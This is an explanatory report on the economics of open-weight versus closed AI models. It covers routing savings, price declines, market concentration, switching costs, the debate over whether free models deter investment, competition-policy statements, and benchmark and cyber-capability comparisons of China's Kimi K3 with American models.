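A company that uses Opus 5 for everything pays $10 per million tokens. Moving 80% of its tokens to GLM 5.3 Flash, at 24 cents, would lower its average price to $2.19, a saving of 78%. Moving half would save 49%. With Google's closed Flash-Lite as the cheap model, the savings would be 76% and 47%, so open weights add only two percentage points in either case. On these prices, the savings come mostly from using smaller models, and the signatories give open weights too much credit for them.

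Hard tasks also tend to use more tokens. If a fifth of the tasks are hard and each uses five times as many tokens as an easy one, more than half of all tokens still go to the frontier model, and routing the easy tasks to GLM 5.3 Flash saves about 43% instead of 78%.

The router also has to recognise which tasks are hard. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) calculated what a perfect router could achieve. They ran 21 models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), then used the results to choose the best model for each question. This matched the accuracy of the best single model on each benchmark at 85% lower cost on average. The figure is an upper limit because a real router doesn't know in advance how each model will perform. Most of the researchers work for Martian, a company that develops routing.

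Working routers save much less. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several routers on 13 leading models and ten sets of questions. The best cut costs by up to 31.7% while matching the accuracy of GPT-5, the strongest single model in the test. Several others could not match GPT-5. The commercial router of OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models, did 24.7% worse than GPT-5, although it chose from a different set of models. Li and colleagues found that routers often failed when the choice of model mattered most, because only one or a few models could answer the question.

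A company may do better than these routers by sorting its work in advance. If one program only files invoices and another only drafts contracts, the company can test a model on each task and needs no router. Open weights help more here, because the company can fine-tune a small model on its own invoices and keep using that exact version. The signatories' claim about "specialized models" is stronger than their claim about price.

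### How much cheaper open models are, and who uses them

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared prices using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service and found that open models cost 90% less than closed models with the same measured intelligence. A 2026 journal version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis reports about the same discount.

In November 2026 the open-model host Hugging Face announced a partnership with OpenRouter. According to SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), which carries machine-written summaries of the announcement, open models cost about a quarter as much as closed ones on average but scored 46 against 65 on benchmarks. Unlike the earlier 90% figure, this average doesn't compare models of equal quality, so the two figures can't show whether the discount has shrunk. The benchmark scores suggest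 that buyers who want the best performance still have to pay for a closed model.

For most of 2025, buyers favored closed models even though open ones were much cheaper. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and found that closed models processed 80% of the tokens and earned over 95% of the revenue. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, gives average prices per million tokens of $1.86 for closed models and 23 cents for open ones. Open models scored about 90% as well as closed ones and typically caught up with a new closed model within 13 weeks, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

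Nagle and Yue estimated what this cost by looking for cases in which users bought a closed model although an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. They then calculated what those users would have paid after switching, and found that average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. They applied this reduction to a market of $35.1 billion and estimated that users missed out on $24.8 billion in savings in 2025, within a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

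That figure is a poor guide to what companies could have saved. OpenRouter handled less than 1% of the market, and the estimate leaves out the cost of switching. Nagle and Yue present it as a measure of how much users value things that prices and benchmarks miss, which could include reliability, trust and habit. Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter.

Since then, open models' share of use on the marketplaces has risen sharply. In December 2025 the investor Tunguz (2025) reported that their share on OpenRouter was stable at 22–25%. By mid-2026 he reported 69.1%, and SnipVote's summary gives 71.7% for November. Kitson (2026) reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that open models processed 56% of tokens in August, their first majority, on a similar service run by the web-hosting company Vercel.

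Token counts overstate the shift to open models, because cheap tokens count as much as expensive ones. If open models had 71.7% of tokens at a quarter of the price, closed models would still receive about 60% of the spending. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because the service is designed to make switching between models easy and so attracts people who want to switch. Its data exclude chatbot subscriptions and models that companies run on their own machines.

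Lower prices have not reduced total spending. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that between early January and mid-November 2026, the number of paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold, while the average price per token fell by 83%. Part of that fall came from customers moving to cheaper models. In the last four weeks of the period, use grew by 39% and spending hardly changed, which fits the signatories' prediction that AI can stay affordable as its use grows, but spending had risen sharply earlier in the year.

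### Why many firms still pay for closed models

For some work, the price of the model hardly matters. Suppose an employee who costs $60 an hour uses AI to draft a contract, and the frontier model costs $2 while an open one costs 25 cents. The open model saves $1.75, which pays for less than two minutes of the employee's time. If its draft takes three minutes longer to correct than the frontier model's, the company spends more overall by using the open model.

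Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* makes a similar argument, comparing the best closed models to an iPhone. A cheaper phone would do, but its owner would put up with many small annoyances, and better performance is worth even more at work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the research group tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own work tasks in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of employees. As long as the best model still makes costly mistakes, buyers have reason to avoid weaker ones.

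Benchmarks may also miss differences that matter to customers. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi points out that prices vary by up to a factor of a hundred among models with similar scores, and that some of the expensive ones still get substantial use. Some customers of these models may be paying for reliability that tests don't measure, and others may not have looked at the alternatives.

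Nagle told Eastwood that companies build tools around a closed model, so switching can be costly in the short run even if it saves money later. Some companies also have security or regulatory concerns about particular developers. Nagle considers other worries mistaken, especially the fear that using an open model makes a company's data public. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model, which makes it less likely that they are choosing models job by job.

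Firms also spend some of their savings on better models. The median intelligence score of models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to the journal version of the same study, quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. If customers keep switching to better models as prices fall, much of their money will go to frontier models, the part of the market where open models have been weakest.

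### Falling prices

Closed models are also getting cheaper, which could make the savings from open ones less important. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises research by Epoch AI, which found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question.

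The economist Tabarrok (2026) concludes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the closed labs less than they appear to. Prices support this conclusion for work that an older model could already do. At o3's price, a million questions of this kind cost $300,000, so a 90% discount would have saved $270,000. At Luna's price, they cost $400, so the same discount saves $360, which is hardly worth the trouble of switching.

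However, Zhu finds a much slower decline. Using 21,024 list prices and 4,605 benchmark scores, Zhu estimates that the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 59%. The price did not fall in the last six months of that period. The data do not establish that the price per completed task fell, though Zhu had reliable token counts for only one point in time and says the study cannot test Epoch's result. Using measured costs per task, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimates that a given level of intelligence costs one-thirtieth of what it did a year earlier.

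Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. Epoch follows the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu estimates prices across the whole market. Zhu also found that developers lower a model's price by only about 7% a year after release, and that the gains come from new models that do more for a similar price. A company that stays with one model therefore misses most of the savings. To get close to Epoch's 13-fold decline, it has to keep switching to whichever model is cheapest, open or closed.

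The signatories' argument still partly holds, because open models give more choices to companies willing to switch. Open models may also be one reason closed ones have become cheaper. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 66% a quarter, and half as fast two years later. They suggest that developers can briefly charge extra before competitors catch up. If some of those competitors publish their weights, restricting open models could slow the fall in closed prices too, but neither study separates the effect of open models from that of closed rivals.

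### Would a ban destroy hundreds of startups?

The startups that wrote to the White House in the same week as the letter made a much stronger claim than the big companies did. Their group, the Little Tech Association, has nearly 200 members. Suhail Doshi, the founder of one member, Particle, predicted "hundreds of companies that instantly die", as quoted in The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. The association's director, Harry Godfrey, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" in an interview quoted in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

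Neither Doshi nor Godfrey gave figures to support this. The association may not have "hundreds" of member companies, and some members, such as Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, would presumably survive. Godfrey was also talking about companies that use open models "from all around the world", while the proposals in the news concerned foreign models, mainly Chinese ones. A White House official told reporters that talk of a ban was "baseless speculation".

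There is little evidence on how many startups depend on open models. In an older opinion article, investors at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wrote that they had met thousands of startups building on open models, but did not say how many would fail without them. The marketplace data show that open models are popular, but the data count tokens, many of which could come from a few very large customers. No published figures show how many American startups use Chinese models, what share of their costs the models represent, or how long it would take them to switch.

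A startup's survival would depend mostly on its margins. For example, a startup that takes in $100,000 a month, pays $10,000 to the host of an open model and spends $70,000 on everything else makes a profit of $20,000. If a closed replacement costs four times as much, the startup's AI bill rises to $40,000 and it loses $10,000 a month. At ten times the cost, the bill equals its entire revenue. But if it had been spending only $1,000 on AI and $79,000 on everything else, it would still make a profit of $11,000 after a tenfold increase in its AI bill.

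These multiples assume that the startup moves to an expensive closed model. It could instead move from GLM 5.3 Flash to Flash-Lite at a little over twice the price, if that model is good enough, or to an American open-weight model if the ban covered only Chinese ones. Startups that buy through a marketplace could often switch quickly, since marketplaces sell easy switching. Those that have fine-tuned a Chinese model would have more work to redo. A ban could plausibly put companies with heavy AI use and thin margins out of business, but nobody has shown that there are hundreds of them.

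## Whether open weights make the AI market more competitive

Most of the savings from open weights come from competition among hosting companies. In the text Nvidia published, the companies behind the letter claim that open weights also create competition in chips, cloud computing and applications. Each layer depends on the one below, because cloud companies fill their data centres with AI chips, developers train and run models there, and application companies build products on the models.

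### How concentrated each layer is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Suppose four developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market. The index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, in this case 3.3.

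Published shares allow a rough version of this calculation for AI. For chips, Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives the computing capacity each designer shipped in the last quarter of 2025. For cloud, Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports shares of worldwide spending from Synergy Research Group. The model shares are forecasts for 2026 that 100 chief information officers at large companies gave to the investor a16z, which signed the letter. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* summarises them.

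| Layer | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia 65.5%, Google 22%, AMD 5%, Amazon 5%, Huawei 3% | about 4,800 |
| Cloud | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle 4%, Alibaba 4% | about 1,350 |
| Models | OpenAI 53%, Anthropic 18%, Google 18% | at least 3,450 |
| Applications | no reliable shares | unknown |

Chips are the most concentrated layer, and the index may understate how concentrated they are. It includes Google and Amazon, which are cloud companies as well as chip designers. Without them, Nvidia's share rises to 89%.

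The cloud figure covers every kind of cloud service, and ownership of AI hardware is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Newer companies such as SpaceX, Anthropic and CoreWeave are growing quickly, but each has only 2% or 3% of the cloud market. Amazon's share of that market fell by three percentage points in a year.

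The model figure is the least certain. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic first with 32%, followed by OpenAI with 25% and Google with 20%, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. Those shares give an index of at least 2,050, much lower than the forecasts in the table imply.

The leading models also change often, which an index taken at a single date does not reflect. The OECD's June 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of developers offering the best performance available at some price point rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually keeps that lead for only a few months. A few large firms can compete hard if none of them stays ahead for long.

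Applications appear to be the most open layer. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that they received more than half of business spending on AI, and counted at least 50 AI products with annual revenue above $100 million. The largest of these, though, sell access to models. *Contested Ground* (2025), an economics paper on generative AI, also finds more concentration in the upper layers of supply, such as chips, than among the products customers use.

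### Ten sellers of one model

In the example with an index of 3,000, suppose the developer with 20% publishes its weights and leaves the selling to others. Ten hosts divide the business equally, with 2% each. The index by seller becomes

40² + 30² + (10 × 2²) + 10² = 2,640

That is equivalent to 3.8 firms of equal size. The change looks small because the two largest developers have kept their shares. Customers of the open model gain more than the index reflects, since they can now choose among ten sellers of the same product.

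Counted by developer, however, the index is still 3,000. One company still decides what the next version will be and whether to publish it.

The ten hosts may not all be independent competitors either. Epoch AI notes that the largest cloud companies sell access to both closed and open-weight models. If the developer with 40% also runs one of the ten hosts, it has 42% of the market and the index is 2,800, so almost half the improvement disappears.

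Even ten unrelated hosts may all rent chips from the same cloud company. That company could raise its prices, and every host would have to pass the increase on. If computing makes up 80% of a host's price, competition among hosts can lower the other 20% and push them to use the chips more efficiently, but it does little to lower the price of renting the chips.

Open weights might weaken Nvidia's position somewhat, because anyone who has them can adapt the model to run on AMD's or Google's chips, while only the developer can adapt a closed model. But the work takes skill, and the OECD lists existing software ecosystems among the barriers facing new chip makers. Cheaper models also increase demand for chips, most of which are Nvidia's.

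*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) also applies the index to open models, using download records for 851,000 models on Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. Downloads are a reasonable sign of a developer's influence but a poor measure of market share, because a single download may serve one hobbyist or all the customers of a large hosting company.

### Easier entry and a ceiling on prices

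A company building an AI product for accountants needs a model but has no reason to train one. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition authorities, argued in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024) that open weights let such companies spend their money on products instead of training. She said open weights could also free investors' money for new applications.

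This overstates the difference a little, since a startup can also begin by renting a closed model. But open weights change its position later on. The developer of a closed model can raise the startup's costs or launch its own accounting product, and the OECD warns that companies active in several layers can favour their own products. With an open model, the startup can move to another host.

Open models can also limit what closed developers charge, even for customers who never use an open model. The most a closed developer can charge is roughly

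price of the open model + value to the customer of the closed model's better results

Suppose an open model costs 50 cents per task, and a closed one saves the customer $2 in corrections. The closed developer can charge up to $2.50. If competition among hosts cuts the open model's price to 30 cents, that maximum falls only to $2.30. If instead a better open model halves the $2 saving at the original 50-cent price, the maximum falls to $1.50. In this case better open models limit closed prices far more than cheaper hosting does.

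Prices in 2026 only partly fit this pattern. On 17 July, the day after Kimi K3's launch, closed American models cost between $4.25 and $50 per million output tokens, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30 then, but *Agent in a Bottle* listed it at $10 by September. Anthropic's Opus models stayed at $25. OpenAI's cut is consistent with a falling price ceiling, but Sol also had closed competitors, and the price lists don't show that K3 caused the cut.

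### Which switching costs remain

Lock-in lets a supplier raise prices. Suppose a company pays $10,000 a month for a closed model and would have to spend $120,000 to move to an equally good one at the same price. Spread over two years, the move costs $5,000 a month, so the supplier can charge up to 50% more than its rival before the customer gains by leaving. If open weights reduced the cost of moving to $40,000, the supplier could charge only about 17% more.

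How far open weights reduce that cost depends on what the customer has built.

| What the customer relies on | With a closed model | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The developer can withdraw it | The customer can keep a copy or find another host |
| A version fine-tuned on its own examples | It usually stays on the developer's service | The customer can take it to another host |
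| Instructions and tests written for the model | A new model may need new ones | They still work if the customer keeps the same model |
| Data held by a cloud company | The customer has to move it | The customer has to move it |
| Tools supplied by the cloud company | The customer may have to rebuild them | The customer may have to rebuild them |
| A long-term cloud contract | It stays in force | It stays in force |

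Open weights make it easier to change hosts than to change models. A company that switches from one fine-tuned open model to a different model keeps its training examples but has to repeat the training, much as it would after leaving a closed model. The letter's promise that customers can "own" the value they create is accurate for the fine-tuned copy, but that copy loses value as better models appear.

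Evidence on customer lock-in is mixed. Only 11% of teams in Menlo's mid-2025 survey had changed provider within a year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. Closed models ran 87% of business workloads at the time. These figures could mean that switching is hard, or that most customers were satisfied. *Contested Ground* finds that businesses tend to use several providers at once, probably because earlier technologies had locked them in. A company with two providers can shift work from one to the other without "changing provider", so a low switching rate doesn't prove that customers are locked in.

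Lock-in may increase as companies give AI agents access to more of their systems. The OECD warns that security concerns could raise switching costs and lead suppliers to bundle AI with security products, which would favour large integrated companies. Open weights do little to prevent this. For example, a hospital that has spent a year checking how one agent handles patient records will not want to repeat those checks on another to save a few cents per task.

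Licences also affect competition. Khan warned that a developer could publish weights under terms that stop others from using them to compete. Moonshot and Mistral have added restrictive conditions to their licences, according to daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up*, a summary of a post. A customer could have a model on its own machines and still need the developer's permission for some uses.

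### The case that free models slow progress

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House AI adviser, made the most serious economic objection to open weights in a 17 July post on X. He argued that they are "inherently decelerationist" because they deter investment in AI, according to the full text archived by onusoz (2026). cloudmagazin (2026) explains that the objection concerns the development of better models, not how fast people adopt existing ones.

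Ball wrote in a June essay, quoted by Willison (2026), that developers have to earn back the cost of a frontier model in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink.

Suppose a hypothetical model costs $5 billion to train. It earns $500 million a month above its running costs until an equally good open model appears, and $50 million a month after that. Over a two-year life, the model earns $5.7 billion if its lead lasts ten months, enough to cover training, but only $3.9 billion if the lead lasts six. A developer that expected the shorter lead would not train the model, even if customers would have valued it at far more than $5 billion.

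Part of Ball's objection applies to any competition, since a closed rival that caught up in six months would also reduce the developer's earnings. Open weights make the problem worse. A closed rival has to recover its training costs, so it will try to keep its price above the cost of computing. Companies that host an open model have no training costs, and competition can push their prices close to the cost of computing.

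If private companies cannot recover the cost of training, someone else has to pay. Ball thinks a world dominated by open weights would probably end in "full AI communism", with governments providing AI as public infrastructure. Ball recalls people lobbying the White House for a federally funded data centre, costing at least $10 billion and perhaps hundreds of billions, where startups could train models at subsidised rates and give them away.

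### The replies to Ball

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an article on the law-and-economics site Truth on the Market, Stout (2026) argues that Ball has confused a commodity with communism. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. Open-source software fits that description, yet private companies and volunteers produce it. Linux replicated many functions of Windows and macOS without destroying the software industry. It became a foundation of Android and cloud computing, and companies made money from products built around it.

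Stout also argues, against Ball, that free models are little threat if customers keep paying for frontier models. If customers leave, Stout argues, they have decided that frontier models are not worth the price, which is ordinary competition.

The Linux argument is good evidence that the state does not have to provide everything that is free. The dilemma is less convincing. A customer who switches to a free model has decided that today's best model is not worth the extra money. That choice does not show whether the customer would give up next year's better model, because nobody using a free copy has to contribute to training either one. Governments grant patents partly for this reason. A drug can be worth far more than it cost to develop, but a company may not develop it if competitors can copy it immediately.

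Ball answered the Linux comparison by saying that frontier AI needs far more capital than ordinary software. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, replies in its newsletter *America Should Out-Open China* that the internet also required vast spending on cables, routers and data centres, yet its core protocols stayed open and profits moved to infrastructure, services and applications. Coin Center accepts that open weights might leave some labs unable to pay for their next model from token sales, but says someone else would pay.

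The comparison with the internet works better for data centres than for models. Cable owners could charge for the use of their cables, just as cloud companies can charge for chips. The internet's protocols were free to use, like open-weight models, but designing them did not cost billions of dollars each time. Ball's argument requires only that total investment fall. If other sources replaced half of the lost investment, progress at the frontier would still slow.

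So far, investment has grown while open models have stayed close behind the frontier. US venture capital reached $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, almost 30% more than in all of 2025, and 86% of it went to AI companies, according to *Record-Breaking Tech Innovation, Investment, Entry and Business Formation in Recent Years* (2026), an article from the technology trade association CCIA. The OECD cites a forecast that capital spending by the five largest US technology firms would rise from $400 billion in 2025 to $660 billion in 2026.

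These figures count against the idea that open weights had already scared investors away. They cannot show how much more people would have invested without open models, and the venture capital figure ends before K3's launch. Cloud spending from July to September was 55% higher than a year earlier, so demand for computing stayed strong after K3. But customers may have spent much of that money running existing models.

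### Who pays for models that developers give away

Some developers can fund open models from other businesses, as Nvidia can from its chip sales. A developer can also sell access to its model before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with K3 for eleven days, and keep selling it afterwards. But once other hosts can offer the same model, Moonshot has to match their prices while still recovering the cost of training.

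Ball suggests that Chinese companies also give models away because they lose little by doing so. They are behind the frontier, and few customers would pay for a second-best Chinese model. Ball thinks ideology also plays a part. If the commercial explanation is right, competition from open weights is least secure when it is most useful, because a developer that catches up with the frontier has something it can sell and therefore a reason to stop publishing.

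Khan described a similar pattern in 2024 as "open-first, closed-later", in which a company uses openness to attract developers and grow, then restricts access once they depend on it. The FTC had accused Meta of doing this to developers of Facebook apps. According to daily.dev, Meta has since stopped releasing the weights of its newest models, and Alibaba increasingly offers its models only through its own service.

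The same pattern weakens one of Stout's arguments. Some American critics regard free Chinese models as dumping, the sale of goods abroad below cost to damage another country's industry. Stout answers that predatory pricing normally works only if the seller can raise prices later, which a company that has given its model away cannot easily do. But the company can charge for its next model. The old weights, which it cannot withdraw, would limit the price increase for a while, but less so each time better models came out.

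Governments may already be paying for part of the supply of open models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi, who works for Google DeepMind, a competitor of open-model companies, sees Chinese industrial policy behind those companies' rise but says the picture is complicated. Coin Center, which favours open models, goes further and writes that Beijing mostly funds the leading ones, but offers no figures. If either is right, American customers owe some of their lower prices to Chinese government support, which could be withdrawn.

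In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue for domestic public funding. They point out that using a model requires computing, further training and oversight. Only a few organisations can provide these, so they want public institutions to help. Ball treats state involvement as the end of the market, whereas Tan and colleagues see it as a complement to open-source AI. The letter's request for public help with computing is close to their position.

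If developers stopped publishing weights, customers would keep the models they already had, and hosts would go on competing to sell them. The price ceiling would weaken first, because each new closed model would widen the quality gap in the formula and closed developers could charge more. Startups that build on open models would have to choose between an ageing model and a closed supplier. The author summarised by daily.dev compares open models to generic medicines, which keep the prices of branded drugs down, and fears that without them a few Western and Chinese labs could capture much of the benefit that customers now get from AI. The comparison also supports Ball, because generics normally arrive only after a patent has given the inventor years to earn back its costs, while open models have recently arrived within months.

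### What competition authorities have said

In a 2024 statement titled "On Open-Weights Foundation Models", FTC staff wrote that open-weight models could drive innovation and competition, give consumers more choice and reduce costs (quoted by Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom). Khan repeated the case that July, but added that it matters who owns the model and what the licence allows, and that criminals can use open models too. Days earlier, the heads of the European, British and American competition authorities had promised to work for fair, open and competitive AI markets in their *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024).

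After Khan left, the FTC removed the staff statement from its website, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. But the new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised open models for letting startups avoid dependence on a closed supplier. Gail Slater, who then led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, quoted that passage approvingly two months later.

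In the speech, *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, Slater said that being able to build on open models "removes a significant barrier to entry" for startups. She added that a truly open model must not depend on a single vendor that imposes restrictions. Many open-weight models might not meet that condition, since one company usually trains each new version and writes the licence. Slater resigned in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Top DOJ antitrust official resigns less than a year after being appointed* (2026).

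In a statement quoted in White & Case's *Eyes on AI*, Khan's FTC successor Andrew Ferguson and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak warned against rushing to regulate AI but wanted the agency to stay vigilant about competition. In August 2026 Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious", citing almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He was more worried that existing monopolies in chips, energy or construction could squeeze the developers who depend on them.

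The OECD sees a similar danger. It credits open-source development with lowering entry costs and putting pressure on established companies' prices, but warns that open standards can also draw customers into ecosystems that benefit a few firms. In *Competition in GenAI*, the European think tank cep also found more competition among models than expected, with computing still the main bottleneck.

Ferguson's assessment only partly supports the signatories. Open models may be one reason developers compete so fiercely, and if so, restricting them could weaken that competition. But if chips and energy are the larger problem, publishing more weights will not solve it, and the extra demand for computing could strengthen the companies that control chips and energy.

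## How restrictions at home could affect competition with China

In the letter on Microsoft's site, the companies warn that premature restrictions on open models could "drive innovation overseas". They don't explain how, but their argument is probably that if Washington limits open releases, American developers will publish fewer or weaker models, and people who want downloadable weights will turn to Chinese ones. Software tools and technical standards would then develop around those models, and chip buyers would eventually choose whatever hardware runs them best.

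Any of these steps could fail to happen. American developers might keep publishing models under mild rules, and users might prefer a closed American model to an open Chinese one. Tools built for Chinese models might work just as well with American ones.

### Two restrictions with different effects

The argument applies to limits on American open models, but the proposals in the news in July would have limited American use of Chinese models.

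| | Limits on American open models | Limits on American use of Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| American developers of open models | They publish less | They face less competition at home |
| American businesses | They rely more on closed or Chinese models | They rely more on American models |
| Businesses in other countries | They have fewer American models to choose from | They keep the same choice |
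| Chinese developers | They gain users everywhere | They lose American users and revenue |

Limits on Chinese models could still push innovation abroad, but less directly. An American startup that had to pay more for AI might lose customers to a foreign rival that could still use Kimi K3, or its founders might move overseas.

The think tank Brookings argues against a ban by comparing AI models to electric cars. High US tariffs keep Chinese cars out, and Brookings blames the tariffs for higher prices, less choice and less innovation in the United States, while Chinese carmakers came to dominate markets elsewhere. The comparison shows that closing the American market does not stop Chinese companies from winning other markets. It does not show that the tariffs helped them, since they might have sold just as many cars abroad anyway.

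### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's K3 made Chinese competition hard to ignore. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them divided among 896 parts called experts. Only 16 experts are active at a time, so K3 needs much less computing per token than its size suggests. It can take in up to a million tokens at once. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the newsletter Interconnected.

K3 was not especially cheap. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, with a discount for repeated input. The output price was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI cut Sol's price. On 23 October, Moonshot launched a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at $2 for input and $10 for output. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that these prices matched those of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and were half those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

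K3's licence may have helped keep its price up. Under a clause quoted by Willison (2026), a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Seven companies were offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, but most charged Moonshot's own input price, so competition among hosts had not yet brought the price down.

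In Moonshot's own tests, K3 came close to the best closed models and sometimes beat them. It scored 42 on SWE Marathon, a coding test, against 35 for Claude Fable 5 and 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On DeepSWE, another coding test, it scored 67.5, against 70 for Fable 5 and 73 for Sol. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed both models overall and that users would notice the difference. Outside rankings broadly agreed. According to Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, K3 came second on the Vals AI index and third on the index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

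Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute, found a much larger gap in hacking ability in a joint assessment published a week after K3's launch. They asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at such work. But K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious kind of success. The leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

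The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the gap reflects ability rather than willingness to help. The results apply only to hacking, and K3's overall cyber rating came from the browser test alone.

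### How far behind open models are

After K3's launch, Lambert estimated that the best open models were three to five months behind the best closed ones, down from six to nine months. In July, this was also an estimate of the gap between China and the United States, because the best open model was Chinese and the best closed ones were American.

On 23 October, Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests into one score, gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points, three fewer than Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Willison wrote that no open or soon-to-be-open model had scored so well against the frontier before. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot released the weights in early November.

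A combined score hides large differences between tasks. On 1 December Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model, Ergo, with results for 13 models on 12 tests. Amazon ran most of the tests itself and took the other scores from public leaderboards. The table gives seven of them.

| Test | Ergo (US, open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China, open) | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
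| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private coding tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (science) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 |

The gap between open and closed models depends on the task. K3.1 Pro, an open model, beats every closed model on DeepSWE, but on Amazon's longest tasks the best closed model scores more than three times as high as any open one. A company could reasonably think the gap has closed if it wants help with short programming jobs, but would find it very wide if it wants an agent to work alone for long periods.

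Among open models, China's K3.1 Pro leads on eight of Amazon's 12 tests and the American model Ergo leads on four, three of which are private. No developer can have trained on the answers to the private tests, but Amazon chose the tasks from its own businesses, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests. So China probably still has the best open model, though its lead over the best American one is now modest.

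### Who uses Chinese open models

The ATOM Project, which Lambert runs, campaigns for stronger American open models and collects figures on their use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

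Lambert and Brand also counted derived models, which people make by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting existing ones. Chinese models were the basis for 10% of new derived models in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. On OpenRouter, the Chinese share of tokens among the most popular open models rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months ending in January 2026.

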